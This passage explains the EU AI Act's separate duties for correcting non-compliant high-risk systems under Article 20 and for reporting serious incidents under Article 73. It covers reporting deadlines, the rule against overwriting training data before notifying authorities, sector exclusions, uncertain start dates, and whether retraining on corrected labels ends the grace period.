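The EU AI Act has separate duties for correcting a system and for reporting harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These duties could apply to a label incident before anyone is hurt.

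The reporting duty begins with a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. This shortens to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

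The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives overwriting training datasets as an example of such a change. A team that corrects its labels after an accident could therefore break the law by saving over the old ones before telling the authorities. The draft also treats a system as malfunctioning if it performs worse than its technical documentation states, as the released detector did. A malfunction is reportable only if it leads directly or indirectly to serious harm, for example when a wrong analysis of a scan causes a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

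The carmaker has neither duty, because the Act leaves motor vehicles and aircraft to separate laws. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and injuries fall under medical device law.

The start date of the reporting duty in Article 73 is unclear. The European Parliament and Council postponed Article 20, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone, so under that text the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the two later dates for reporting as well. Those dates are probably right in practice, because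 the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed. The page also still describes the Commission's guidance as a draft, although the Act required the guidance by August 2025.

Systems on the market before the later dates have a grace period, which ends if the provider makes a significant change to the design. The Act's new recitals don't specify whether retraining on corrected labels counts as one. If it does, a provider that fixes an old label error would have to make the whole system comply with the Act, while one that leaves the error alone could keep selling the same model. A provider should get the authority's view in writing before it retrains, and shouldn't delay warning users while it waits.
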